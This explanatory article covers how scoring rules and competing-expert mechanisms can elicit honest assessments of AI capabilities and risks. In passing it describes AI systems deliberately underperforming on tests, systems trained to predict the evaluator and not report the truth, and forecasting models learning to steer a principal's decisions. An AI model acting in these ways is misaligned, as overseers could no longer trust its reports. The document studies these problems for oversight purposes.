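# Eliciting Honest Expert Assessments of AI Capabilities and Risks with Competing Reports and Scoring Rules

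## The questions, the experts and the meaning of an honest report

Expert elicitation means collecting judgements from people who know more about a question than whoever must act on the answer, whom economists call the principal. In decisions about artificial intelligence, the principal may be a regulator, a minister, an insurer or a company's board. The principal wants to know what a model can do, or how likely an accident is, but usually cannot check what the experts report. An expert who stands to gain from one answer can therefore slant the report towards it.

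Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules that give people an incentive to reveal what they privately know. It offers four families of rules for expert assessments. A principal can score each forecast once the outcome is known. It can pay a second expert to correct the first expert's report. It can have two experts argue before a judge, a person or model that knows less than either of them and reaches the verdict. If nobody will ever learn the answer, it can score experts by how their reports relate to one another. All four aim to get experts to say what they believe, even when they contradict each other. Which rules a principal can use depends on whether and when anyone learns the answer.

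### Three questions

The first kind of question can be settled quickly, such as whether a named AI model will complete a given cyber test by a given date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building such a test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed each time. Anyone who had given a probability for this question beforehand could then be scored on it.

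The threshold question, whether a given model crosses the line that its developer has defined as dangerous, is harder. OpenAI's line for cyberattacks is the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach it. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (deliberately well-defended) critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. According to the Financial Express article *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters*, OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra had crossed the line.

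Only a costly audit can answer the threshold question, and even then two auditors may disagree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. By contrast, Anews reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) that, after Zero Energy, researchers said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

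The extinction question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Experts can't be paid according to the answer, because nobody would be left to collect if it is yes, and most of today's experts will be dead by the time a no is confirmed. Worse, a forecaster who cares only about payments that someone can receive should report a probability of zero, whatever they believe, because zero earns the most in every world where payment happens. People have given probabilities anyway, and in forecasting tournaments the specialists' probabilities were far from those of the practised generalists.

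### The experts and what they want

Staff at an AI laboratory see unreleased models and internal test results that nobody else sees. They may also own shares whose value depends on a release, or want their employer to look careful. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a launch, but a private firm may need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Any evaluator also gets more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one. Academics have published positions to defend. Forecasters are often generalists with a measured track record. They mostly want a high rank, which is close to wanting accuracy, but a contest with a single prize can reward a risky forecast over a sober one. These incentives don't show that any particular expert is dishonest, but they do mean that a principal cannot assume experts care only about accuracy.

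AI systems are the newest experts, and a principal may ask them about other models or about themselves. A system might deliberately underperform when tested. For AI systems, training reward takes the place of payment. The developer's software scores each answer, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. A theorem that honesty is the best policy under some scoring rule is then a claim that training with that rule should produce honest answers.

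That claim can fail even where the theorem holds. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system trained to label pieces of computer code as correct or faulty. A human engineer supplies the feedback and is always right on the training examples. The system could therefore earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. These two approaches give different answers only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where a principal would want the help. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes occur in training and follow a pattern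 that the system can learn, every fully capable system ends up predicting the evaluator.

The theorem shows that developers can't be certain training will produce an honest system, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong in practice. It also covers only methods that reward behaviour, so it wouldn't apply if a developer could read a system's beliefs from its internal workings. Still, it shows that a rule that rewards honesty may not produce an honest system. This is much less of a problem with human experts, who can read the rule and work out what it rewards.

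### Honest reports and honest disagreement

An honest report states what the expert believes, whether or not the belief is true. Friedl and colleagues likewise call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. AISI's forecast about Zero Energy was wrong, but nothing suggests that AISI did not believe it. When the report is a probability, it is honest if it matches the probability the expert actually assigns.

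Two honest experts can disagree, and reports can also differ because one expert is not honest. A principal who receives conflicting reports has four possible sources of the disagreement to consider.

- *Different information.* A laboratory engineer has read the logs of an internal test and an academic has not. If they pooled what they know, the gap would narrow.
- *Different priors.* A prior is the probability that someone starts from before seeing the evidence. Suppose a model passes a trial that a model above the danger threshold is four times as likely to pass as one below it. An evaluator who began at 50% should now say 80%. One who began at 10% should say about 31%. They have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly, and they remain far apart.
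- *Different interests.* One expert believes 30% and writes 10% because a low number speeds a release.
- *Different readings of the question.* Zero Energy had a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Somebody who takes "complete the test" to mean the test as designed could answer no where AISI answers yes.

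These call for different remedies. Sharing evidence helps with the first, and sharper wording with the last. Incentives are the remedy for conflicting interests, but an interest can also change what an expert believes. An engineer who owns shares can sincerely come to think the model is safe, and the report is then honest but biased. Differing priors have no quick remedy, and much of the theory sets them aside by assuming a common prior, meaning that all experts began with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. That is a fair approximation for two people reading the same kind of test log, but a poor one for the extinction question, where much of the argument is about the starting probabilities.

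In a real case, the sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart. Irregular and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra against different targets, so they had different information, but they may also have meant different things by "hardened". We can't tell from their verdicts alone how much of the disagreement comes from each.

Experts can contradict each other for reasons other than honest disagreement. A contrarian departs from the others to gain a reward, as when a forecaster who agrees with the crowd's 30% reports 5% in the hope of being the only winner. An assigned advocate argues the side they were given, like a student in a school debate. Advocacy can help a judge by bringing out arguments that would otherwise stay hidden. But an advocate who argues that "the model is dangerous" may or may not believe it, so a principal who counts the assigned advocates on each side learns only how it assigned them.

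### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the principal asks for the probability that a model will complete the test by the date, and the expert believes it is 0.3. The outcome is 1 if the model does and 0 if it does not. An obvious penalty, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. The expert expects to lose 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 by saying 0.3, but only 0.30 by saying 0.

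Squaring the distance repairs this. Glenn Brier proposed the squared loss in 1950 for weather forecasts, and he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* the outcome, the Brier loss is (*p* − *y*)². The expert who believes 0.3 now expects to lose

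- 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by saying 0.3,
- 0.25 by saying 0.5,
- 0.30 by saying 0.

In general, if an expert believes *q* and states *p*, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The expert's report affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report does at least as well in expectation as any other report, and strictly proper if an honest report does better in expectation than every other.

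The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. The expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With natural logarithms, the same expert expects to lose about 0.61 by saying 0.3 and 0.69 by saying 0.5. The two rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic loss is infinite if an expert states zero for something that then occurs. This matters a good deal for rare disasters. An expert who believes 1% and says 0 adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss, so the Brier rule gives little reason to take care. Under the logarithmic rule, the same report makes the expected loss infinite, although no principal could collect an infinite penalty.

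Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it proper, a property that *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) uses to design payments for peer reviewers. A principal can therefore turn the Brier loss into a fee of $1,000 minus $1,000 times the loss. Our expert then expects $790 for honestly reporting 0.3 and $750 for saying 0.5. Saying 0.35 brings an expected $787.50, so a small lie costs the expert only $2.50.

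Small misreports reduce an expert's expected fee so little that a modest outside interest can make them worthwhile. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, use the case of a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of an extreme storm and then spends on flood barriers in proportion to the answer. A scientist with ties to a construction firm gains from a high number. If the expert in the example above also earns $100 times the probability it states, its best report moves from 0.3 to 0.35. At $1,400 times the probability, its best report is 1. Doubling the fee halves the distortion but does not remove it. The paper proves that this problem is not specific to the Brier rule. If the decision responds to the experts' beliefs at all, no finite budget guarantees a decision free of manipulation. The possible distortion grows at least in proportion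 to the ratio of outside stakes to budget. Any plausible fee is small compared with the fortune a laboratory employee's shares might gain from a launch.

Proper scoring rules also assume that the expert maximises expected utility, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out. When the rule pays in money, the arithmetic above also assumes that the expert values each dollar equally. An expert who dislikes gambles may report a probability closer to 0.5 than they believe, because the Brier fee for reporting 0.5 is $750 whatever happens.

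A principal who consults the same experts repeatedly can reward those who score well by giving their later reports more weight instead of paying them. This works as a reward for experts who want influence. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that such a weighting scheme rewards honesty if and only if the formula that updates the weights is a proper scoring rule.

### Equilibrium, and which equilibrium

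Under the Brier rule, an expert's score depends only on its own report and the outcome. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other experts do, provided that the expert cares only about the score and cannot influence the event.

Without an outcome to score against, a principal usually has to accept a weaker guarantee of honesty. For example, two auditors might each examine a model against the danger threshold. Each audit comes out "above" or "below" and is right nine times in ten, independently of the other. Beforehand, both auditors thought the two answers equally likely. The principal cannot check the result, so it pays each auditor $1 if their reports match. If both report what they found, their reports match when both are right (probability 0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), so each expects 82 cents. The table gives the first auditor's expected payment.

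| First auditor's strategy | Second auditor reports honestly | Second auditor always says "above" |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | $0.82 | $0.50 |
| Always say "above" | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Report the opposite of the finding | $0.18 | $0.50 |

The middle column shows that if the second auditor is honest, the first does best by being honest too. The same holds with the roles reversed. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by being the only one to change. It is not a dominant strategy, because when a colleague always says "above", an honest auditor earns half as much as one who does the same. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if honesty is an equilibrium or, in a stronger sense of the term, a dominant strategy. The matching rule is incentive compatible only in the weaker sense.

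Even the weaker result depends on the prior. An auditor who started at 5% and then found "above" would see only about a 36% chance that the other auditor had found the same, and would do better to report "below". A principal who knew that both auditors started at 5% could adjust the payments to correct for this, but could not calculate the adjustment if the experts' starting points were different and unknown.

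The right-hand column shows that two auditors who both say "above" every time are also in equilibrium, and they earn the full dollar without opening a log file. Two who always say "below" are in equilibrium too, as are two who always report the opposite of what they found. Calling honesty an equilibrium therefore means only that honest experts have no reason to stop being honest. It is a much stronger claim that honesty is the only equilibrium, and far fewer mechanisms can support it. An intermediate hope is that honesty will be what game theorists call a focal equilibrium, one that participants settle on because each expects the others to. Making truth-telling focal is the stated aim of *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016). Human professionals may well expect honesty from each other, but two AI systems trained together on the matching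 rule might not. If both happen to say "above" too often early in training, the reward will push them to say it even more.

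## Scoring two forecasters against the outcome

If the outcomes of even a random sample of the questions will become known, a principal can keep a single expert honest by paying them according to the Brier or logarithmic scoring rule. Principals hold contests between two experts to learn which one forecasts better, or in the hope that competition will make both work harder. Whether the experts stay honest in a contest depends on its payment rule.

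### A prize for the closer forecast

Suppose a principal asks two forecasters whether a model will complete a cyber test by a given date, and promises a prize to the one with the lower Brier loss. Both believe the probability is 0.6. If both report 0.6, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 0.5 chance of the prize. If one reports 0.61 while the other stays at 0.6, the one who exaggerates wins whenever the model completes the test, which raises their chance of the prize to 0.6. The exaggeration adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier loss.

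The rival can reply with 0.62. Each forecaster gains by going slightly above the other until both say 1. Neither then gains by dropping below 1, because the lower forecaster wins only if the model fails, which has probability 0.4. Both saying 1 is the only equilibrium, so both forecasters tell the principal that the model is certain to succeed even though they agree that the chance is 60%.

Paying forecasters based on the difference between their scores makes honesty a dominant strategy again. Each forecaster receives a flat fee plus $1,000 times the amount by which its Brier loss is below the rival's. The rival's loss depends on the rival's report and the outcome, and the forecaster can't change either, so it does best by reporting honestly to minimize its own expected loss. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.6 and its rival reports 0.6, reporting 0.61 now loses 10 cents in expectation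 and reporting 1 loses $160. One forecaster's gain is the other's loss, so the principal's total payment is fixed in advance and the pair can't raise their joint income by colluding.

This works only if the forecasters care about the money and not about finishing first. A principal who publishes the scores as a ranking, or gives the next contract to the top scorer, is again rewarding forecasters for finishing first.

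Most prediction tournaments rank their entrants. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the resulting dishonesty to noise in the outcomes. A single yes-or-no outcome gives little information about an event's probability. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores badly and a careless one who said 40% scores better. Weak forecasters therefore often win by luck, and a strong one can improve its chances of winning by imitating them.

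Their first theorem concerns a hypothetical contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities and scores forecasts against them. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium even with a single prize. The proof assumes that the questions are independent and alike, that the forecasters' errors are independent of each other, and that each forecaster considers its own estimate the most likely true value, and other values less likely the further they are from it. A second theorem shows that the best forecaster wins more often when forecasts are scored against a less noisy standard.

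No organiser knows the true probabilities, so WOMAC (short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") estimates them. It scores each forecaster against the average forecast of the other entrants who came closest to the outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues tried it on data from two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They scored everyone with both WOMAC and ordinary squared error on random sets of 5 to 40 questions. The WOMAC scores were better at predicting the forecasters' errors on ten other questions.

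That is good evidence that WOMAC identifies skilled forecasters faster, but it doesn't show that forecasters would be more honest under WOMAC, because these people had entered under the usual rules. Nor has anyone proved that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC. The method also needs many forecasters. With only two, the average of "the most accurate others" is the rival's forecast, so each forecaster's score is the distance between the two forecasts, and every contest ends in a tie.

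An organiser can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best strategy by adding chance to the contest. A scheme called ELF holds a lottery on every question, in which a better score gives better odds, and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. However, the number of questions ELF needs to find the best forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of entrants. In an ordinary contest among honest forecasters, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no significant competition has used ELF.

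### Forecasts that decide what happens

Paying the difference works because a forecaster cannot change the outcome. If the principal acts on the forecast, the forecaster can.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because a forecast of 70% or lower leaves the risk at 90%, and any higher forecast reduces it to 20%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by predicting exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as a forecast can get without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

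The unit can avoid this by asking separately for the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken, a forecast conditional on each action always has a correct answer. But this is of little use if the forecaster earns more by giving a different answer.

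Suppose a company can release a model under plan A, which has a 0.6 probability of being incident-free, or plan B, which has a 0.05 probability. It asks one forecaster for both probabilities and adopts the plan the forecaster rates more likely to be incident-free. It pays the forecaster by the logarithmic scoring rule, under which scores closer to zero are better.

- An honest forecaster says 0.6 and 0.05. The company adopts plan A, and the expected score is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673.
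- A forecaster who says 0.04 for plan A and 0.05 for plan B makes the company adopt plan B. The expected score is 0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 = −0.199.

The forecaster scores better by steering the company into plan B, which has a 95% chance of an incident. Nobody will catch the lie about plan A, because the company never tries that plan and the forecast for plan B was honest.

The Brier rule has the same flaw. Its expected loss is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where the second term measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally the forecaster can't change that term, but when the forecast determines which plan is chosen, it also determines the term's value, which is 0.24 for plan A and 0.0475 for plan B. A forecaster paid for accuracy therefore prefers plan B, even though it is more likely to fail.

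Othman and Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule makes a lone forecaster honest about that action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards correctly predicting an incident as much as correctly predicting none. Boeken and colleagues show more broadly that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general elicit correct forecasts when those forecasts may influence events in any way.

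A principal with only one forecaster therefore has to give something up, such as always taking the best action. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) showed that a lone forecaster will be honest if every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, the company could adopt plan B one time in a hundred, multiplying the score by 100 when it did and by 100/99 when it adopted plan A. The forecaster's expected pay would then be the same whichever plan it favoured. However, the company would have to carry out plan B whenever it was drawn, which no sensible company would do if an incident could be catastrophic.

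The company could instead give up symmetry and pay for good results, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a suitably small proper score to such a payment makes the forecast for the chosen action honest as well. If the company pays $1,000 for an incident-free release, minus $500 times the Brier loss, an honest forecaster expects $480 under plan A and about $26 under plan B, so they have no reason to prefer B. Hudson objects that the principal must then value every possible outcome in advance. That is easy for "incident" and "no incident" but hard for most real decisions.

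Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring the forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the truth, which removes the reward for predictability. For example, if the same plan were tried twice independently, the principal could multiply the forecast's error on one trial by its error on the other. The expected value of that product is (*p* − *q*)², with no second term. But a company can usually release a model only once, so it would rarely have a second trial.

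### Hudson's joint scoring rules

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule, lets the principal take the best action every time, and adds a second forecaster. The procedure has three steps.

1. Every forecaster states a probability for each action.
2. For each action, the principal considers only the most favourable forecast. It then takes the action whose most favourable forecast is best.
3. Once the outcome is known, the principal scores the forecasts for the action it took. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores.

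With two forecasters, the third step uses the difference payment from the contest above, so each is paid their own score minus the other's. If a forecaster moves the company to plan B, whose outcome is easier for both to predict, both scores rise equally and the forecaster gains nothing.

The table applies the rule to the two plans, again with logarithmic scores. It lists the plan the company adopts and the first forecaster's expected score.

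| First forecaster's report | Rival is honest (0.60 for A, 0.05 for B) | Rival understates A (0.04 for A, 0.05 for B) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Plan A, 0 | Plan A, +1.275 |
| Says 0.04 for A | Plan A, −1.275 | Plan B, 0 |
| Says 0.70 for B | Plan B, −0.963 | Plan B, −0.963 |

The lie that greatly benefited a lone forecaster now fails, because the company sees the rival's 0.60, adopts plan A anyway, and scores the liar on a forecast of 0.04. The two could agree to tell the lie together, and the company would then adopt plan B, but either of them could gain 1.275 by breaking the agreement. Overstating plan B does change the decision, but the inaccurate forecast lowers the score of the forecaster who makes it.

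Hudson's main theorem generalises this. With two or more forecasters, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, and in every equilibrium the principal takes the action it would have chosen had it known the true probabilities. This is much stronger than the usual claim that honesty is one equilibrium among several. The proof uses the fact that the scores always sum to zero and that in equilibrium every forecaster expects a score of exactly zero. If the forecasts led the principal to a worse action, at least one forecaster could expect to score above zero by correcting them, so the forecasts could not have been an equilibrium.

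A principal may find it hard to ignore all but the most optimistic forecast. Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the principal can average the forecasts instead, provided it ranks actions by expected utility or something close to it. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh several who understate how good the best action is. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proposes fixing this by having the principal occasionally leave out one randomly chosen forecaster from the average.

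According to the paper's uniqueness theorem, any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this kind of honesty must be a proper score minus the average of the others' scores, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that AI systems trained to predict the results of actions are unlikely to acquire the right incentives by accident. A developer would have to build in the competition deliberately.

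The guarantee covers only the action taken. In the example, a forecaster could report anything between about 1 in 60 million and 0.6 for plan B without letting the rival gain from the error. The company would learn the true probability for plan A and almost nothing about plan B. To learn both, it can choose at random among the actions it would be willing to take, which makes honesty strictly best for all of those actions. Unlike with a lone forecaster, this doesn't require giving a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen. Hudson also describes a rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree. But if anyone's forecast is even slightly wrong, that rule picks actions without regard to what the principal wants.

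A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Under that assumption, honest forecasters never disagree, but disagreement is often the reason for asking a second one. The incentive to steer can return as soon as their beliefs differ. Suppose the first forecaster still believes the probabilities are 0.6 for plan A and 0.05 for plan B, but knows the rival will honestly report 0.5 and 0.55.

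- If the first forecaster is honest, the company adopts plan A, and the forecaster expects to beat the rival by 0.02.
- If it says 0.5 for plan A, the rival's 0.55 for plan B becomes the highest number. The company adopts plan B, and the first forecaster expects to win by 0.59.

The first forecaster has no stake in plan B and thinks it will almost certainly go wrong. It keeps quiet about plan A because it expects the rival's forecast to be most wrong under plan B. The difference payment removes the reward for predictable outcomes, but it gives a forecaster who knows more than its rival a reason to want the outcomes that the rival gets wrong. Hudson names differing information as an open problem for the theory.

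The experiments address it only slightly. Hudson built a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson trained models to predict outcomes and let them learn from how their forecasts affected the principal's choice. Models trained on ordinary accuracy learned to steer that choice. They became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate across all actions, and the principal's results levelled off early. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved on both measures and the principal's results kept rising.

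One version of the zero-sum training scored a model against an exact copy of itself. Another randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both versions prevented steering. In a second experiment, on models that had already learned to steer, the version with two different forecasts removed steering faster and more fully than training in which forecasts did not influence the choice. Hudson takes this as a sign that some disagreement is harmless. But two forecasts from one network differ far less than those of a laboratory engineer and an outside critic, and neither copy has advance information about where the other is wrong.

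### Experts who gain from the decision

Up to this point the forecasters have wanted only a good score. An expert who also gains from a higher or lower number will shade its report, and a short derivation shows by how much. Suppose the expert believes *p* and reports *r*. It pays a penalty of *k* dollars times the squared error and gains *b* dollars from outside for each unit of reported probability. Leaving out any fixed fee, it expects

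*br* − *k*(*r* − *p*)² − *kp*(1 − *p*).

Raising the report a little brings in *b* per unit and costs 2*k*(*r* − *p*) per unit. The two are equal when

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*),

which is the best report unless it falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With *k* = $1,000 and *b* = $400, an expert who believes 0.3 reports 0.5. To keep the distortion to 0.02 at most, the principal has to raise *k* to $10,000. A negative *b* describes an expert who gains from a low number. If an engineer's shares would be worth $1 million more at a reported risk of 0 than at a reported risk of 1, keeping the distortion within 0.02 takes a stake of $25 million.

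If the principal knew *b*, it could subtract the distortion, but experts have no reason to disclose *b* accurately. Adding a second forecaster doesn't help when the pay is the difference between two scores, because the rival's score is still a constant and the best report is still *p* + *b*/(2*k*). Hudson's rule gives an interested expert another way to influence the decision, because it counts only the most favourable forecast for each action. In the table, a forecaster could get plan B adopted by reporting 0.70. At $1,000 per point of score, this would cost the forecaster $963, so it would be profitable for anyone who stands to make more than that from plan B.

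The formula assumes that the decision changes smoothly with the report, but many decisions about AI depend on a threshold, and these are far easier to manipulate. Suppose a regulator allows a release if the reported risk is below 10%. An expert who believes the risk is 11% but reports 9% gets the release through at an expected cost of 40 cents with a $1,000 stake, or $400 with a $1 million stake. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the ideal decision jumps at some point, no budget can guarantee that the gap between the actual and ideal decisions is less than one-sixteenth of the jump, however small the outside interest.

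A principal can reduce the problem by letting the decision change gradually, for instance by widening access to a model as the reported risk falls. Wüthrich and colleagues designed a payment rule for such decisions. It is still proper but penalises errors more heavily where the report most affects the decision. If access changes only between a risk of 5% and one of 15%, the rule penalises errors most in that range. They prove that no mechanism can do much better for decisions that change in straight-line segments.

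Consulting more experts can also help. When a decision follows the experts' average report, the worst distortion is roughly proportional to

(total outside interest ÷ total budget) × (slope of the decision)² ÷ number of experts.

The first quantity is the experts' total interest. A group of twenty experts in which only one has a stake is much safer than that expert alone. If all twenty own the same shares, the total interest is twenty times as large and the advantage disappears. Wüthrich and colleagues add that spreading a fixed budget over more people gives each of them less reason to work hard on the forecast.

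If the outside interest comes from a bribe, the principal can sometimes eliminate manipulation. In Wüthrich and colleagues' flood-barrier example, the city spends between $30 million and $130 million, depending on the experts' average answer. A construction firm makes a 5% profit on whatever the city spends and offers experts a share of the spending. The firm must pay that share on the whole sum, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway, but the bribe gains it only the profit on the extra spending that exaggerated reports cause. If the experts' payments for accuracy are high enough, the bribe costs more than it earns, and a rational firm doesn't offer one. A budget of $100 million is enough with one expert, $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100.

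The proof requires that the decision change without jumps and that the city always spend something. A regulator who allows or blocks a release based on a fixed threshold meets neither condition.

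## Paying a second expert to correct the first

A principal can ask two experts in turn, rather than at once, and pay the second for improving on the first's report. Any rule of this kind can be called a "second-opinion mechanism", though there doesn't seem to be an established game of that name in the research on overseeing AI. Boston College's project description *Using Game Theory to Make AI Safe Enough* proposes that people get second opinions from AI advisers and calls it essential that the advisers choose not to collude, but it gives no payment rule.

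*The Greedy Doctor Problem* is the closest match to this idea. It is a thought experiment about a patient who cannot check a diagnosis. Paying two doctors only when they agree fails in the same way as paying two auditors for matching reports. A variant pays one doctor only when both say "healthy" and the other only when both say "treatment". In a small simulation, pairs of learning programs failed to cooperate under this rule. When the programmer forced them to use both diagnoses equally often, about half the pairs learned to report the opposite of what they saw. Both rules reward agreement, so neither doctor gains by correcting the other.

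### Paying for a better forecast

The economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules in 2003 as a way to run prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of an event. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) treats such a market as a sequence of experts who earn a proper score for the information they add.

1. The principal publishes a starting forecast.
2. Each expert in turn sees the current forecast and may replace it.
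3. When the outcome becomes known, each expert receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

Suppose the question is whether a model will complete a cyber test, and the principal uses the logarithmic rule. The forecast starts at 0.2, and the first expert raises it to 0.5. The second expert believes the probability is 0.3 and reports that. The table shows each expert's payment and its expected value for someone who believes the probability is 0.3.

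| Change to the forecast | Model completes the test | Model fails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert moves it from 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.916 | −0.470 | −0.054 |
| Second expert moves it from 0.5 to 0.3 | −0.511 | +0.336 | +0.082 |
| First expert honestly moves it from 0.2 to 0.3 | +0.405 | −0.134 | +0.028 |

The second expert expects to earn 0.082 by correcting the first. If the first expert also believed 0.3, it expected to lose 0.054 by exaggerating, when it could have expected to earn 0.028 by reporting honestly. The second expert would then have had nothing to correct and earned nothing by agreeing, and it would have expected to lose 0.154 by reporting 0.1.

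The forecasts in the middle cancel out, so the principal pays only for the improvement from the starting forecast to the last one. At $1,000 per point, a principal who starts at 0.2 owes at most $1,609 in total, however many experts take part.

As in a contest that pays the difference between two scores, honesty is the best strategy for an expert who reports once and has no outside stake. An expert who can report twice may do better by bluffing. Suppose the first expert believes 0.3 but reports 0.5, and a misled colleague then raises the forecast to 0.6. If the first expert still believes 0.3, correcting the forecast to 0.3 earns an expected 0.184. The bluff and the correction together earn an expected 0.130, compared with 0.028 for reporting 0.3 at the start.

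### When the judge's belief replaces the outcome

Market scoring needs an outcome to score reports against. For the threshold question, the principal may have only a judge's belief after reading the reports. Using that belief in place of the outcome pays the experts for matching the judge's belief rather than for predicting the outcome.

Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and the second expert agrees with it, but has a misleading argument that would bring the judge's final belief to 0.9. If the expert reports 0.9 and the principal scores that report against the outcome, the expert expects to lose 1.033. If the principal instead scores it against the judge's final belief, the expert expects to gain 0.794 because, like the forecaster in the intensive care unit, it can change what it is predicting.

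Any argument that experts will be honest under such a rule must therefore rely on assumptions about the judge. The proposals below all assume, in different ways, that a judge who had heard everything would reach the right answer.

Katja Grace's proposal, "How to buy a truth from a liar", needs only one expert. The principal has a yes-or-no question and can check that each piece of evidence is real, but can't tell what the expert has left out. The principal pays the expert a fixed sum each time the principal changes their mind within a set period. An expert who stops while the principal is wrong could earn one more payment by revealing the remaining evidence, so a greedy expert stops only when the principal has the right answer. The principal might be tempted to hide a change of mind to avoid paying. To prevent this, they can commit to acting on their stated belief when the period ends.

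The argument assumes that the full evidence would lead the principal to the truth and that the expert cares only about the payments. Even if both assumptions hold, the scheme can be expensive. Suppose the principal leans slightly towards "safe", and the expert holds ten test logs that indicate danger and nine equally strong ones that indicate safety. Revealing them all at once changes the principal's mind once. Revealing them alternately, starting with danger, changes it nineteen times. The principal reaches the same final answer but pays nineteen times as much, and may be left with the wrong answer if the period ends early. Hubinger (2020) reports in *AI safety via market making* that Paul Christiano eventually judged the scheme untenable because a liar who plans ahead would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces.

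Christiano's own proposal uses bets to save the judge's time. In *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), two experts disagree, and the judge would need a long time to understand the dispute. Each expert bets on what the judge would conclude after hearing both sides. If one of them won't bet, the judge can declare the matter settled. If both accept odds of two to one, each thinks it has at least a two-thirds chance of winning. The judge can then take both bets, collect $200 from the loser, pay the winner $100, and keep the difference. The judge raises the stakes until the experts' odds agree or the profit is large enough to pay for a hearing. If the odds agree, the judge uses them as the answer without hearing the arguments.

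Experts can settle claims within the argument in the same way. Christiano's example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America. If one expert lies about the total, the other challenges the figure for a country, then for part of that country, and so on down to a single hill. They can bet with points that each represent a minute of the judge's attention. If there are *N* similar claims, Christiano suggests staking at most 1/√*N* of the points on any one (a tenth for a hundred claims), so that luck doesn't decide the dispute.

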